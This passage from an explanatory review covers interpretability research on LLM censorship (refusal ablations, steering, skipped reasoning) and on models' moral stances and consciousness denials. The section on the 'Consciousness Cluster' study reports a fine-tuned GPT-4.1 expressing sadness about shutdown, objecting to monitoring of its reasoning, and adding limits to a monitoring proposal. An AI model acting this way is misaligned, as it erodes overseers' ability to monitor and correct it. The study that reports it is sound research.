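Frank used 120 pairs of questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. Frank then measures how unlikely that answer is after each of the two questions, as a penalty *L* (the average negative logarithm of each token's probability). The gap between them is

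*G* = *L*(sensitive) − *L*(control)

Next, Frank copies one head's activations from one question into the other and measures the penalty again:

necessity = [*L*(sensitive) − *L*(sensitive, with the head's activations from the control)] / *G*

sufficiency = [*L*(control, with the head's activations from the sensitive question) − *L*(control)] / *G*

Suppose the penalty is 3 after the sensitive question and 1 after the control, so *G* is 2. If copying one head's activations lowers the penalty from 3 to 2.98, that head's necessity is 0.02/2, or 1%. A gate should score high on both measures, since it should help start the process and keep it going, while amplifiers should score high mainly on necessity.

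Frank also removed the best candidate in each of three models, to see whether later heads then contributed less to a refusal:

| Model | Necessity of the candidate gate | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effect in Qwen3-8B is small but probably real. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, and the combined score was never as high. The head attends to the sensitive words in a question, while the later heads attend mostly to formatting and position. In a test with 20 pairs, removing this head weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at a similar depth. However, the most influential random head reached 7.7%. Frank also ran the copying test on only ten of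 the 1,152 heads, so another head could score higher.

A more basic problem is that the gap may not measure censorship. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen even in a model that censors nothing, so a head that merely passes on which event the question is about would score on both measures. Refusals can't account for most of the gap, because Qwen3-8B rarely refused. Three language models classified its answers to the 120 sensitive questions and labelled nine as refusals, eight of them on Tiananmen, and 84 as factual. Human raters counted more refusals but disagreed widely. In a separate run where an automatic check found nine, one rater counted 22 and another 44.

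Feed-forward layers also supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal across the 120 pairs, and about 61% on questions about a single topic. On a related measure, copying the activations of the strongest feed-forward layers had a larger effect than copying those of the gate head. Frank has not broken these layers down into features, so a large part of the mechanism remains unexamined.

### When heads disappear, do refusals?

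A change in an internal measure matters only if it changes what the model writes. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini, first with automatic scoring and then with human raters who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automatic scoring | Refusals, human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| The candidate gate | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
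| Five heads in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

No single attention head or layer sustained the refusals on its own, but ten of the 768 heads (1.3%), scattered over several layers, accounted for most of them. This pattern fits neither a single switch nor a mechanism spread evenly through the network. The ten heads also had a larger effect than the 26 heads, so which heads are involved matters more than how many.

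The experiment has two gaps. Frank didn't test ten randomly chosen heads from several layers for comparison, which would have shown how much of the effect came from general disruption. The human-scored test used harmful requests, not political questions, and the first test presumably also used harmful requests, since Phi-4-mini refuses few political questions. We have no comparable test of Qwen's refusals on Tiananmen.

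The result may not carry over to other models either. In Gemma 2 2B, internal measures had suggested a gate, but altering all the candidate groups at once only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. Single heads also seem to matter less as models grow. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and in all four the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. The effect was smaller by a factor ranging from 1.3 in Qwen3 to more than 50 in Qwen2.5.

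### A switch or a dial?

We might expect a filter to be either on or off. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, treat refusal as a matter of degree. They sampled several possible openings of a model's answer to each prompt and gave each opening a value *f*, from 1 for a full refusal to −1 for full compliance. The prompt's refusal score weights these values by the probability *p* of each opening:

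score = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + ...

A model that refuses outright with probability 0.6, partly refuses (*f* = 0.5) with probability 0.1, and complies with probability 0.3 scores 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.35.

Cyberey and Evans then looked for a direction in the activations that tracks this score. In eight models, the correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and its score ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Steering a model along the direction changed its refusals gradually. With the activations at a neutral point, the models refused about half the time.

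This doesn't rule out a switch, because the prompts mixed harmful and harmless instructions, and a mechanism with only two states could also produce a high correlation. The average refusal rate can decline smoothly even when no single answer changes by degrees, for example if ten questions each flip from refusal to answer at a different steering strength. The direction also came from harmful requests, so it may not be the one involved in political censorship.

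Frank found a similar gradual curve for politics. Weakening the political signal in Qwen3-8B reduced refusals on Tiananmen questions step by step, from all eight to none. Strengthening it made the model refuse some control questions about other countries. Refusals reached 75% for the controls paired with Xinjiang and with internal Party politics. The model never refused the controls paired with Hong Kong and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but gave slanted answers instead. The same signal can lead to a refusal or a slanted answer, depending on the rest of the question. With only eight questions per subject, the percentages are imprecise.

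In one example from Cyberey and Evans, censorship looks more like a dial than a filter. They steered a distilled DeepSeek model away from a direction associated with censorship and asked it about Taiwan's independence. Without steering, the model upheld the One-China principle. With some steering it acknowledged that the matter was complex, and with more it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. If a filter had been blocking one particular answer, the model would have given that answer once the filter failed. Instead, the answer changed with the amount of steering, so it isn't clear which answer, if any, is the model's real one.

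### Reasoning that stops before it starts

R1's habit of leaving its reasoning empty before a censored answer is another possible trace of a gate. Cyberey and Evans measured it in three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The prompts were 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones, and 1,455 on subjects that other researchers expected the Chinese government to object to:

| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning: harmless | Skipped reasoning: harmful | Skipped reasoning: sensitive | Refused: harmful | Refused: sensitive |
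|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.0% | 1.9% | 59.8% | 6.6% | 24.9% |
| 7B | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 23.0% | 32.4% |
| 32B | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 25.7% | 43.6% |

A gate would produce a sharp, topic-specific change like the jump from a few percent to between 60% and 75%. Harmful requests rarely triggered the jump, so it is specific to politics.

These figures conflict with *R1dacted*, in which R1's distilled models censored fewer than one in 300 English questions. Prompt format may explain part of the difference, because it affects whether these models can skip their reasoning. Either way, DeepSeek's training passed on a good deal of R1's censorship to them.

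The model skipped its reasoning almost every time it refused a question on a sensitive subject, but in a third or more of the answers it skipped its reasoning without refusing. Many of these answers repeated the government's position. Cyberey and Evans found that questions about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping's personal wealth mostly drew refusals, while those about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang mostly drew official-sounding answers. This fits Frank's idea of routing, in which one kind of detection can lead to different policies.

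Questions that aren't about China can also trigger the censored response. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, a question that a list of forbidden names would not have caught, the 7B model skipped its reasoning and began "In China, we adhere to the core socialist values".

Skipping the reasoning could cause the refusal, or something earlier could cause both. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested this in a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way. In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, the model skipped reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. So it also skipped reasoning in about 96 of the 150 non-refusals. Some of those were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers in line with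 the Party's position.

Rager and colleagues then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answers, and it refused only three. The empty reasoning is therefore mostly a symptom of refusal rather than its cause, at least on harmless questions. They didn't run the same test on sensitive subjects, where missing reasoning might matter more.

They also argue that skipping the reasoning makes a refusal more likely even when the model goes on to answer. As evidence, they measured how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" over "Okay" as its next word, and found that the difference was 3.43 times as large without the reasoning. This supports their argument only if "Sorry" was already ahead with the reasoning. If "Okay" was ahead by 1 with the reasoning and by 3.43 without it, the ratio would be the same but a refusal would have become less likely.

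### Politics or safety?

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen might use the same mechanism to refuse to help a criminal. Frank compared the political direction with the safety direction and found them almost unrelated in Qwen3-8B, the distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, with cosines no higher than 0.07. In GLM-4, they were nearly identical in the early layers (0.93) when the political questions covered a narrow set of topics, but not when the set was broader (0.16).

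Unrelated directions suggest that most of these models detect political and harmful questions separately, but the two kinds of refusal may still share a later step. Small samples can also give misleading results. In Yi, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

Frank also found that Qwen3-8B's political direction is unrelated to GLM-4's (a cosine of 0.004), and concluded that the models learned independent representations. The low cosine doesn't support this conclusion, because each network has its own arbitrary coordinates and the same concept would usually point in unrelated directions in two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to train a translation between two models before they could compare such features.

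Yadav and colleagues designed a test that removes politics from the activations but keeps the rest of the request. They built 3,600 prompts, half from posts that X had removed or withheld in five countries and half from questions sensitive in China, which they rewrote for six countries. They then used a concept-erasure method called LEACE, which changes the activations so that no linear probe can tell political prompts from a comparison set, here harmful prompts about cultural taboos. Such a probe should be right nearly 100% of the time before the erasure and 50% of the time, or at chance, after it.

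If politics triggers a model's refusal, erasing the request's political content should make the model start to answer. If the model refuses because the request is dangerous, the erasure should change little. An answer would be good evidence about what the trigger detects, but not about where it is in the network or how many parts it has. The erasure could also remove more than intended. Qwen3-8B confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, which shows that a model can start to answer because it no longer represents the question correctly.

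Yadav and colleagues apply the same logic to wording, with the bland question about whether a model can discuss a topic. They measure the difference as

susceptibility = 1 − (refusal rate on bland questions / refusal rate on original prompts)

A model that refuses 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the bland ones has a susceptibility of 0.75, because three-quarters of its refusals disappear when the loaded content is removed. The remaining refusals count as censorship, and by this standard most of the seven models tested censor to some degree. The study covers only "hard" censorship, meaning explicit refusals, and leaves out "soft" censorship such as selective framing, which is how the newest Qwen models respond.

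### A filter, a distributed mechanism or both?

Refusals seem to resemble a filter in their behavior but not in their internal structure. Refusals on Tiananmen depend more on the topic than the tone and use stock phrases, and at least one model that refuses in Chinese has the facts in English. But the components that produce them look scattered, with attention heads in several layers and a large contribution from feed-forward neurons.

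For slanted answers, however, the ablations have not reliably uncovered another answer behind them, so training may simply have made the Party's account the most likely text. Frank attributes the behaviour to fine-tuning, which "installs" routing over knowledge the model keeps. But the study doesn't compare any Chinese model with its own base version, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of Chinese pre-training text.

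Rager and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-weight model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which answered questions on Chinese political subjects that DeepSeek's version refused. The Llama model's answers show what the network would have said without DeepSeek's fine-tuning. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can add political refusals, although it doesn't cover slant.

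The American company Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship. At full precision, the fine-tuned model refused none of the sensitive subjects in the test. But when Rager and colleagues tested a compressed copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, it refused ten groups of subjects, sometimes repeating DeepSeek's stock refusal word for word. Perplexity's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025.

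This compression rounds the weights. If Perplexity's training had moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding to two decimal places would make both 0.50 and erase the change. The return of the old refusals suggests that Perplexity's training had left DeepSeek's mechanism in the weights and suppressed it with many small adjustments, much as preference training suppressed the toxic neurons in GPT-2. This is a conjecture, because rounding alters weights throughout the model and nobody has traced which lost adjustments brought the refusals back.

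## Do philosophical positions behave like political ones?

A model can also have a stance on philosophical questions, such as whether consequences alone make an act right (consequentialism), whether some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks (moral realism), what makes someone the same person over time (personal identity), and whether the model itself is conscious. There is less evidence about these stances than about political ones. The most relevant experiments cover moral judgement and models' claims about their own consciousness, but not moral realism or personal identity.

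### Verdicts, reasons and refusals

Researchers who looked for a left–right direction could label lawmakers with scores based on their votes. Few people have a comparable public record of their moral theory, and moral theories have no parties whose members repeat the same positions in millions of documents.

A model's verdict on a case is also weak evidence of which ethical theory it applies. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example of deceiving a friend. A Kantian may refuse because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian because it would do more harm than good. The two disagree in cases such as a lie that would save a life. Researchers therefore have to score a model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

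That is difficult even for human raters, according to *Where Paths Split* (2026). The paper proposes that models have internal decision points where their reasoning becomes either utilitarian or deontological (deontology judges acts by duties and rules). It measures steering by the probability that the model's next word is "utilitarian" or "deontological". This measure is precise, but a model can become more likely to produce a label without reasoning any differently.

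Refusals can be mistaken for philosophical positions, just as they can for political ones. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One of their cases was the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. Himmelreich repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied wording in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026). GPT-4o's low rate came from safety refusals when it was asked for advice ("Should I...?"). When asked whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, all four models gave answers that Himmelreich counts as utilitarian.

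So rewording the question revealed an answer that the refusals had hidden, as the filter account predicts. But that answer is weak evidence of a utilitarian stance, because many opponents of utilitarianism also think that diverting the trolley is permissible. The footbridge version, in which saving the five requires pushing someone to their death, better distinguishes utilitarianism from rival theories. Reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers to that version than other models did, but they also often refused or gave non-utilitarian answers.

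### Moral and legal concepts before and after fine-tuning

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, worked with moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, with their fine-tuned versions. Using about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, they computed directions from differences in average activations. They then measured how well each direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from a baseline of ordinary social norms:

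separation = *W* / *σ*

Here *W* is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, and *σ* is the standard deviation. If every loyalty post scored 0.4 above the baseline and the standard deviation were 1, the separation would be 0.4.

All seven base models separated all five foundations, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. The lowest values are a much weaker signal than Tam found for party. Yu and colleagues report that every AUC was above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

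After fine-tuning, the separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selectively "rewires" a structure built during pre-training. Part of Qwen's decline may come from their method, since they compared the two versions at the layer where the base model did best. The separation rose in Llama and Mistral even though this choice favored the base models.

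Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with steering strength. Steering of the same relative strength had about 3.5 times as much effect on the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as on its base version, but two to four times less effect on fine-tuned Qwen models than on their base versions. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Moral and political answers therefore seem to share some parts of the network, as we would expect from the distributed account.

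As with the left–right direction, though, a model can recognise loyalty without valuing it.

An informal experiment on legal principles had a different result for base models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases for how much each decision relied on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Open models then processed the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule, and ridge probes were trained to predict the five scores from the activations at the last token. In most fine-tuned models, the probes outperformed more than 99% of probes trained on shuffled scores. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B was an exception, with results no better than noise. In base models, the probes didn't consistently outperform those trained on shuffled scores.

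This could mean that fine-tuning added the legal concepts, but the task favours fine-tuned models. A base model hasn't learned to treat the prompt as a request for a ruling, so it may represent the principles at the tokens that describe the facts but not at the last token. Forty-nine cases are also very few for a probe with thousands of input activations.

Copying activations from the fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B into its base version made the base model cite the expected principles. The base model could therefore already use the copied signal, which is more consistent with fine-tuning adding a new connection than a wholly new ability. In most other models, copying activations produced incoherent text.

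Steering Gemma towards a principle made it cite that principle in 11 of 25 cases where it hadn't before, but lowered the principle's rank in 4. Steering away removed the principle in 5 cases but made it more prominent in 7. Tam's political completions were similarly uneven. The signal in Gemma came from many attention heads rather than a few specialized ones.

### Two vectors that do the same thing

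Xu and Sun tested whether steering can select a particular moral theory in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. To get a vector for each theory, they took a model's activations under an instruction to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian and subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the model responded to new dilemmas. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 for both theories.

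Instructions in the prompt worked well, raising the requested theory's score relative to the other's by 0.75 to 1 point. Scores under the two steering vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses matched word for word.

The explanation lies in how Xu and Sun built the vectors. Each can be split into a shared part *s* and a part *d* that differs between the theories:

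Kantian vector = *s* + *d*

utilitarian vector = *s* − *d*

If the vectors were (4, 1) and (4, −1), their shared part *s* would be (4, 0) and the part where they differ, *d*, would be (0, 1), so *d* would account for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the real models the figure was 5% to 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of telling a model to apply an ethical theory without naming one.

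Political steering has mostly avoided this problem because subtracting one side's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share. The equivalent for moral positions is to push along *d* alone. At the same scale as the original vectors, this produced only about a tenth of the effect of prompting. The method can separate some opposites, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved responses in different directions.

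The models could clearly reason as either a Kantian or a utilitarian when asked, but one direction at one layer gave little control over which theory they used. This is consistent with a distributed mechanism, but also with a compact one elsewhere in the model. Because the experiment tested reasoning on request, it doesn't show which theory a model favours by default.

### Is a denial of consciousness a script?

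Among philosophical topics, both accounts are most plausible for models' statements about their own consciousness. A denial could be a stock answer triggered by the topic, like a refusal to discuss Tiananmen, or part of a broader self-description the model has learned. In either case, the denial is evidence about the model's stance but not about whether the model is conscious.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models on political, philosophical and personal statements. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), models with 52 billion weights endorsed statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90% to 95% consistency, higher than for any other attitude tested. This was true of both base and fine-tuned models, although an online review, *the state of ai consciousness research*,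 describes the tendency as weaker in base models.

Later denials of consciousness therefore probably don't strengthen a tendency the base model already had, though OLMo 3's political lean may have developed that way. But a base model that claims to be conscious may only be imitating people, who wrote most of its training text and say they are conscious.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the denials through the training of small Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The standard denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed other claims of experience. When Šekrst removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, most of this self-description disappeared and the models moved back towards their base behaviour.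 Removing the template had a greater effect than any rewording of the question.

This resembles a gate, because fine-tuning added a response that depends on a trigger and left the older behaviour in place. But the trigger was the format of a conversation, not the subject of consciousness, and Šekrst attributes the response to an assistant character that the format calls up. That character wasn't very consistent, since the fine-tuned model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary. These models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and larger ones with more fine-tuning may describe themselves more coherently.

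DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 larger models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then completed a survey about the experience. Kimi K2.5 denied having preferences in only 2.5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 100% of the surveys. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5% and 85%. A gate that responds to words about inner experience would produce such a jump. The two answers are also compatible, because a model can choose a prompt without claiming to feel anything. DeTure argues that the denials are trained misrepresentations, but this assumes that the models have the states they deny.

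### Looking for another answer behind the denial

Berg and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's denials of consciousness conceal a different answer. They told the model to focus on its own focus, without mentioning consciousness, and then asked whether it was conscious while steering it with features whose labels concern deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. The researchers suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience.

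Their control conditions make this less convincing. Without the instruction to focus on itself, the model never claimed to have subjective experience, whichever way they steered it. If steering merely removed a filter that hid a claim of consciousness, the claim should have appeared there too. The instruction may have helped create the claim. Berg and colleagues also found that the model scored 0.44 on a test of truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The whole gap could come from amplification making the model less truthful. In general, the effects of feature steering can change with the layer, strength and context.

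Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, looked for a hidden answer without steering. They trained a probe on questions with known answers, some of which they had told the model to answer falsely, so that the probe would detect the correct answer rather than the model's output. They then applied it to 51 questions about consciousness. This table shows the average probability of "yes":

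| Model | Are humans conscious? Output | Are humans conscious? Probe | Is the model conscious? Output | Is the model conscious? Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen3 32B to answer "yes" to everything, it claimed to be conscious, but the probe's reading for those claims stayed below 0.35. The model seems to represent "no" as the correct answer, which is evidence against a gate hiding an internal "yes". This doesn't show that the answer is independent of fine-tuning, because training could have changed what the model represents as correct. The results are preliminary, and two other types of probe were less reliable.

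Kaiser and Enderby didn't use the instruction that tells the model to focus on itself, so their study doesn't directly contradict Berg's. They suggest that Berg's features may track compliance with fine-tuning rather than dishonesty. If so, suppressing those features would change the model's position instead of revealing one it already had.

### Training a model to claim consciousness

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while identifying as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said it deserved moral consideration. When invited to edit a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added limits to protect the privacy of AI reasoning.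 It remained cooperative, and its views on being tested with hostile prompts didn't clearly change.

This resembles the spread from economics to crime, but it is weaker evidence for the distributed account. Many people argue that conscious beings deserve moral consideration and shouldn't be destroyed, so the model may have learned one new claim and drawn familiar conclusions from it. There is no similar argument connecting a view on capital taxes to a taste in music.

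GPT-4.1 already linked these ideas before fine-tuning. When Chua and colleagues told the original model to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after fine-tuning, and much further. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 also shifted in these directions after fine-tuning, but less.

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) tested whether training a model to express feelings, or not to, affects its abilities. They trained both versions of five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and compared each pair. Most differences on tests of reasoning, bias and other skills were small. In all five pairs, the version trained to express feelings scored lower on a test of common misconceptions, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Training can therefore change how a model describes itself with little effect on its other abilities, as one would expect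 if the self-description were a script. But these tests didn't cover attitudes to shutdown or moral status, where Chua and colleagues found the changes.

The denials may also be part of a broader effect than a script about AI. Šekrst cites a 2026 study by Kim and others (a different group from the one that studied lawmakers), which found that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, to animals and to natural objects. A stock answer about AI consciousness would not change a model's views on animals.

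## Which tests would tell the two accounts apart?

A refusal about Tiananmen, a slanted answer about Tibet and a denial of consciousness could each come from a filter or from a stance spread through the weights. The answers alone rarely show which. This table gives the result that each cause predicts, in its pure form, for six kinds of test:

| Test | External filter | Trained-in gate | Distributed stance |
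|---|---|---|---|
| Run the weights without the service | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour stays | The behaviour stays |
| Ablate the suspected component | Blocked questions stay blocked | A different, coherent answer appears, but only on the gated topics | The lean barely changes |
| Remove growing numbers of components | Blocked questions stay blocked | The behaviour collapses early and other abilities survive | The lean fades slowly and other abilities fade with it |
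| Fine-tune on one topic | Blocked questions stay blocked | Answers may change on other gated topics, but not elsewhere | Views shift on unrelated subjects, in a consistent direction |
| Copy parts between the base and tuned models | Blocked questions stay blocked | A few copied parts create or remove the behaviour | The effect grows with the amount copied |
| Reword or translate the question | Blocks follow particular words | The behaviour follows the topic, whatever the wording | The lean persists but varies in strength |

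The four middle tests change the model, so only the company that runs an external filter could try them with the filter in place. Even then, an output filter might give different results because the changed model would produce different text for it to scan.

### The reasoning behind the predictions

Running the weights alone is the best way to identify an external filter, but it can't distinguish a gate from a distributed stance, because both are in the weights.

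Ablation can in principle separate the two accounts, because only a gate blocks an answer that ablation could reveal. But removing the few components that produce a compact stance would also make the old behaviour disappear. Researchers would therefore learn more from what the model writes afterwards than from how much of the old behaviour is gone. GLM-Z1 would suit a strict version of this test, because it describes Tiananmen accurately in English but refuses to in Chinese. Researchers could record the English answers, remove the suspected gate, and check whether the Chinese answers then contain the same facts.

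If ablation has no effect, the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place. For example, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one small model, ablation showed the strongest signal for a repeated word in layers 13 to 15, but the edit that best stopped the repetition was in layers 10 and 12.

Fine-tuning a model on one topic tests which of its opinions share parts of the network. Suppose researchers train a censored model to answer frankly about Tiananmen. If one gate covers all the forbidden subjects, the model may also start to answer frankly about Tibet, but its views on taxes should stay the same. If the stance is distributed, its views on taxes should shift too, and training on the opposite answers should reverse the shift. A broad shift could still have a compact cause, such as a change in the character the model adopts.

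Copying activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version shows what fine-tuning added. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the same text and replaced the tuned model's activations with the base model's along one direction only. The tuned model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning text, so training had made use of that direction. For comparison, they repeated the swap along differences between the base model's activations at random tokens. This is a stricter control than a random direction, which may have almost no effect on the model's computation.

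If the base model already has the slant, copying its activations into the tuned model won't remove it. That result would suggest that the slant came from pre-training rather than from a gate that fine-tuning installed. Copying weights can add to this evidence, because activations in a late layer may differ only because earlier layers changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies both. On one task in Llama 3.1 8B, two measures of the effect gave nearly the same heads and neurons, so the choice of measure probably didn't create the pattern.

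If copying activations at a single layer has little effect, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave two models prompts that demonstrated a simple task, such as translating English into Spanish. They copied activations from these prompts into prompts with scrambled demonstrations. Copying at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying at that layer and every later one.

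Rewording a question mainly helps to identify keyword filters. A version without the forbidden words should get past such a filter, but a gate should still detect the subject. However, an operator can also use a second language model as a filter, and it would detect subjects as well as a gate does. Translating the question gives results that are harder to interpret, because R1's censorship weakened in some languages even though it was in the weights, and a distributed stance can also vary between languages.

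### Four levels of evidence

Frank sorts claims based on probes into four levels, and argues that most published studies stop at the lowest:

| Level | What researchers show | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | A probe separates sensitive prompts from controls in its own training set | The two sets of prompts differ in some way |
| Held-out generalisation | The probe recognises a sensitive topic that was absent from its training set | The model represents a general category |
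| Causal intervention | Removing the direction changes the behaviour | The direction affects the behaviour |
| Failure analysis | The altered model goes wrong in a particular way | What information the direction contains |

Separability and held-out generalisation don't distinguish the two accounts. A gate needs to detect political topics, but a model with a distributed stance will represent them too, and so will a model with no stance.

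Causal intervention shows that a direction matters, but it doesn't show how many components write it or whether it blocks anything. Both the invented network with 1,000 neurons and one with a single decisive neuron would pass this test.

Failure analysis is the most direct way to test the two accounts. If the altered model gives an accurate answer that it had been refusing to give, the direction acted as a flag and the model already had the answer. If the model still argues the government's case in milder terms, there is no evidence that it had another answer. If the model can no longer give the facts at all, the result doesn't favour either account, because the intervention may have destroyed the answer it was meant to reveal.

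A negative result can easily mislead. In a small experiment on gender stereotypes, with eight stereotyped prompts and eight neutral ones, Frank found a direction for stereotypes, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. Frank suggests that the model detects stereotypes but has no concentrated routing that acts on them. However, a bias spread over many directions would give the same result, and a test with so few prompts could easily miss a modest change.

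### Reading a removal curve

Researchers can count components with a removal curve, which shows how much of a behaviour survives as they remove more and more of the network. None of the four levels provides this count. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Models A and B each have 400,000 components, counting neurons and attention heads. On 100 political questions, each favours the government in 70 answers and its critics in 30, a slant of 40 points. Researchers rank the components by how much the slant falls when they remove each one alone. They then remove the components in that order and measure the slant on new questions, because some components will have ranked highly on the original questions by luck. They also measure accuracy on other topics, such as geography and science.

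| Components removed | A: slant | A: accuracy on other topics | B: slant | B: accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| 40 (0.01%) | 26 | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| 400 (0.1%) | 2 | 79% | 38 | 80% |
| 4,000 (1%) | 2 | 77% | 32 | 75% |
| 20,000 (5%) | 0 | 62% | 18 | 58% |
| 40,000 (10%) | 0 | 48% | 8 | 43% |

When researchers remove 0.1% of Model A's components, its slant score falls from 40 to 2 and its other answers barely get worse, so the slant is concentrated. To find out whether the slant comes from a gate, the researchers have to read the new answers, because a score of 2 could result from balanced answers, a nearly equal mix of propaganda and criticism, or nonsense. Frank answers that match what the model says in another language would be good evidence of a gate.

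Model B's slant shrinks only as the model deteriorates. Much of the later decline may be unrelated to politics, because a model that picks sides at random also has a slant of zero. Removing components at random would help show whether the ranked ones are distinctly political. If removing a random 5% of components lowered B's slant to 20 and its accuracy to 60%, the ranked components would be hardly more political than any others. If it left the slant at 38, the ranked components would be a real political group, though a large one.

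Suppose model C's slant falls from 40 to 16 when researchers remove 0.1% of its components, then declines slowly as they remove more. Splitting the questions by topic can explain this intermediate curve. Say half the questions concern subjects sensitive in China and half concern taxes and schools. If C's slant started at 64 on the first half and 16 on the second, and the removal lowers the first to 16 without changing the second, C probably has a compact mechanism for Chinese politics on top of a broad lean. If both halves started at 40 and fell to 16, the removed components contributed to a general lean, and the rest of that lean comes from components that the ranking missed or placed lower.

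Real networks can produce both steep and intermediate results on similar tasks. Shih and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights to follow a series of moves while keeping track of a hidden value. Under one set of rules, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect of editing that value. Under slightly different rules, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and cutting four links together removed 68.7%. In both cases, the researchers could edit the value by changing just one or two directions. A signal that is easy to edit can therefore reach the output by a concentrated or a scattered route.

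### Planting the cause

Nobody knows the true cause of Qwen's slant, so nobody can check whether a method has found it. Researchers could instead test the methods on models where they planted the cause themselves.

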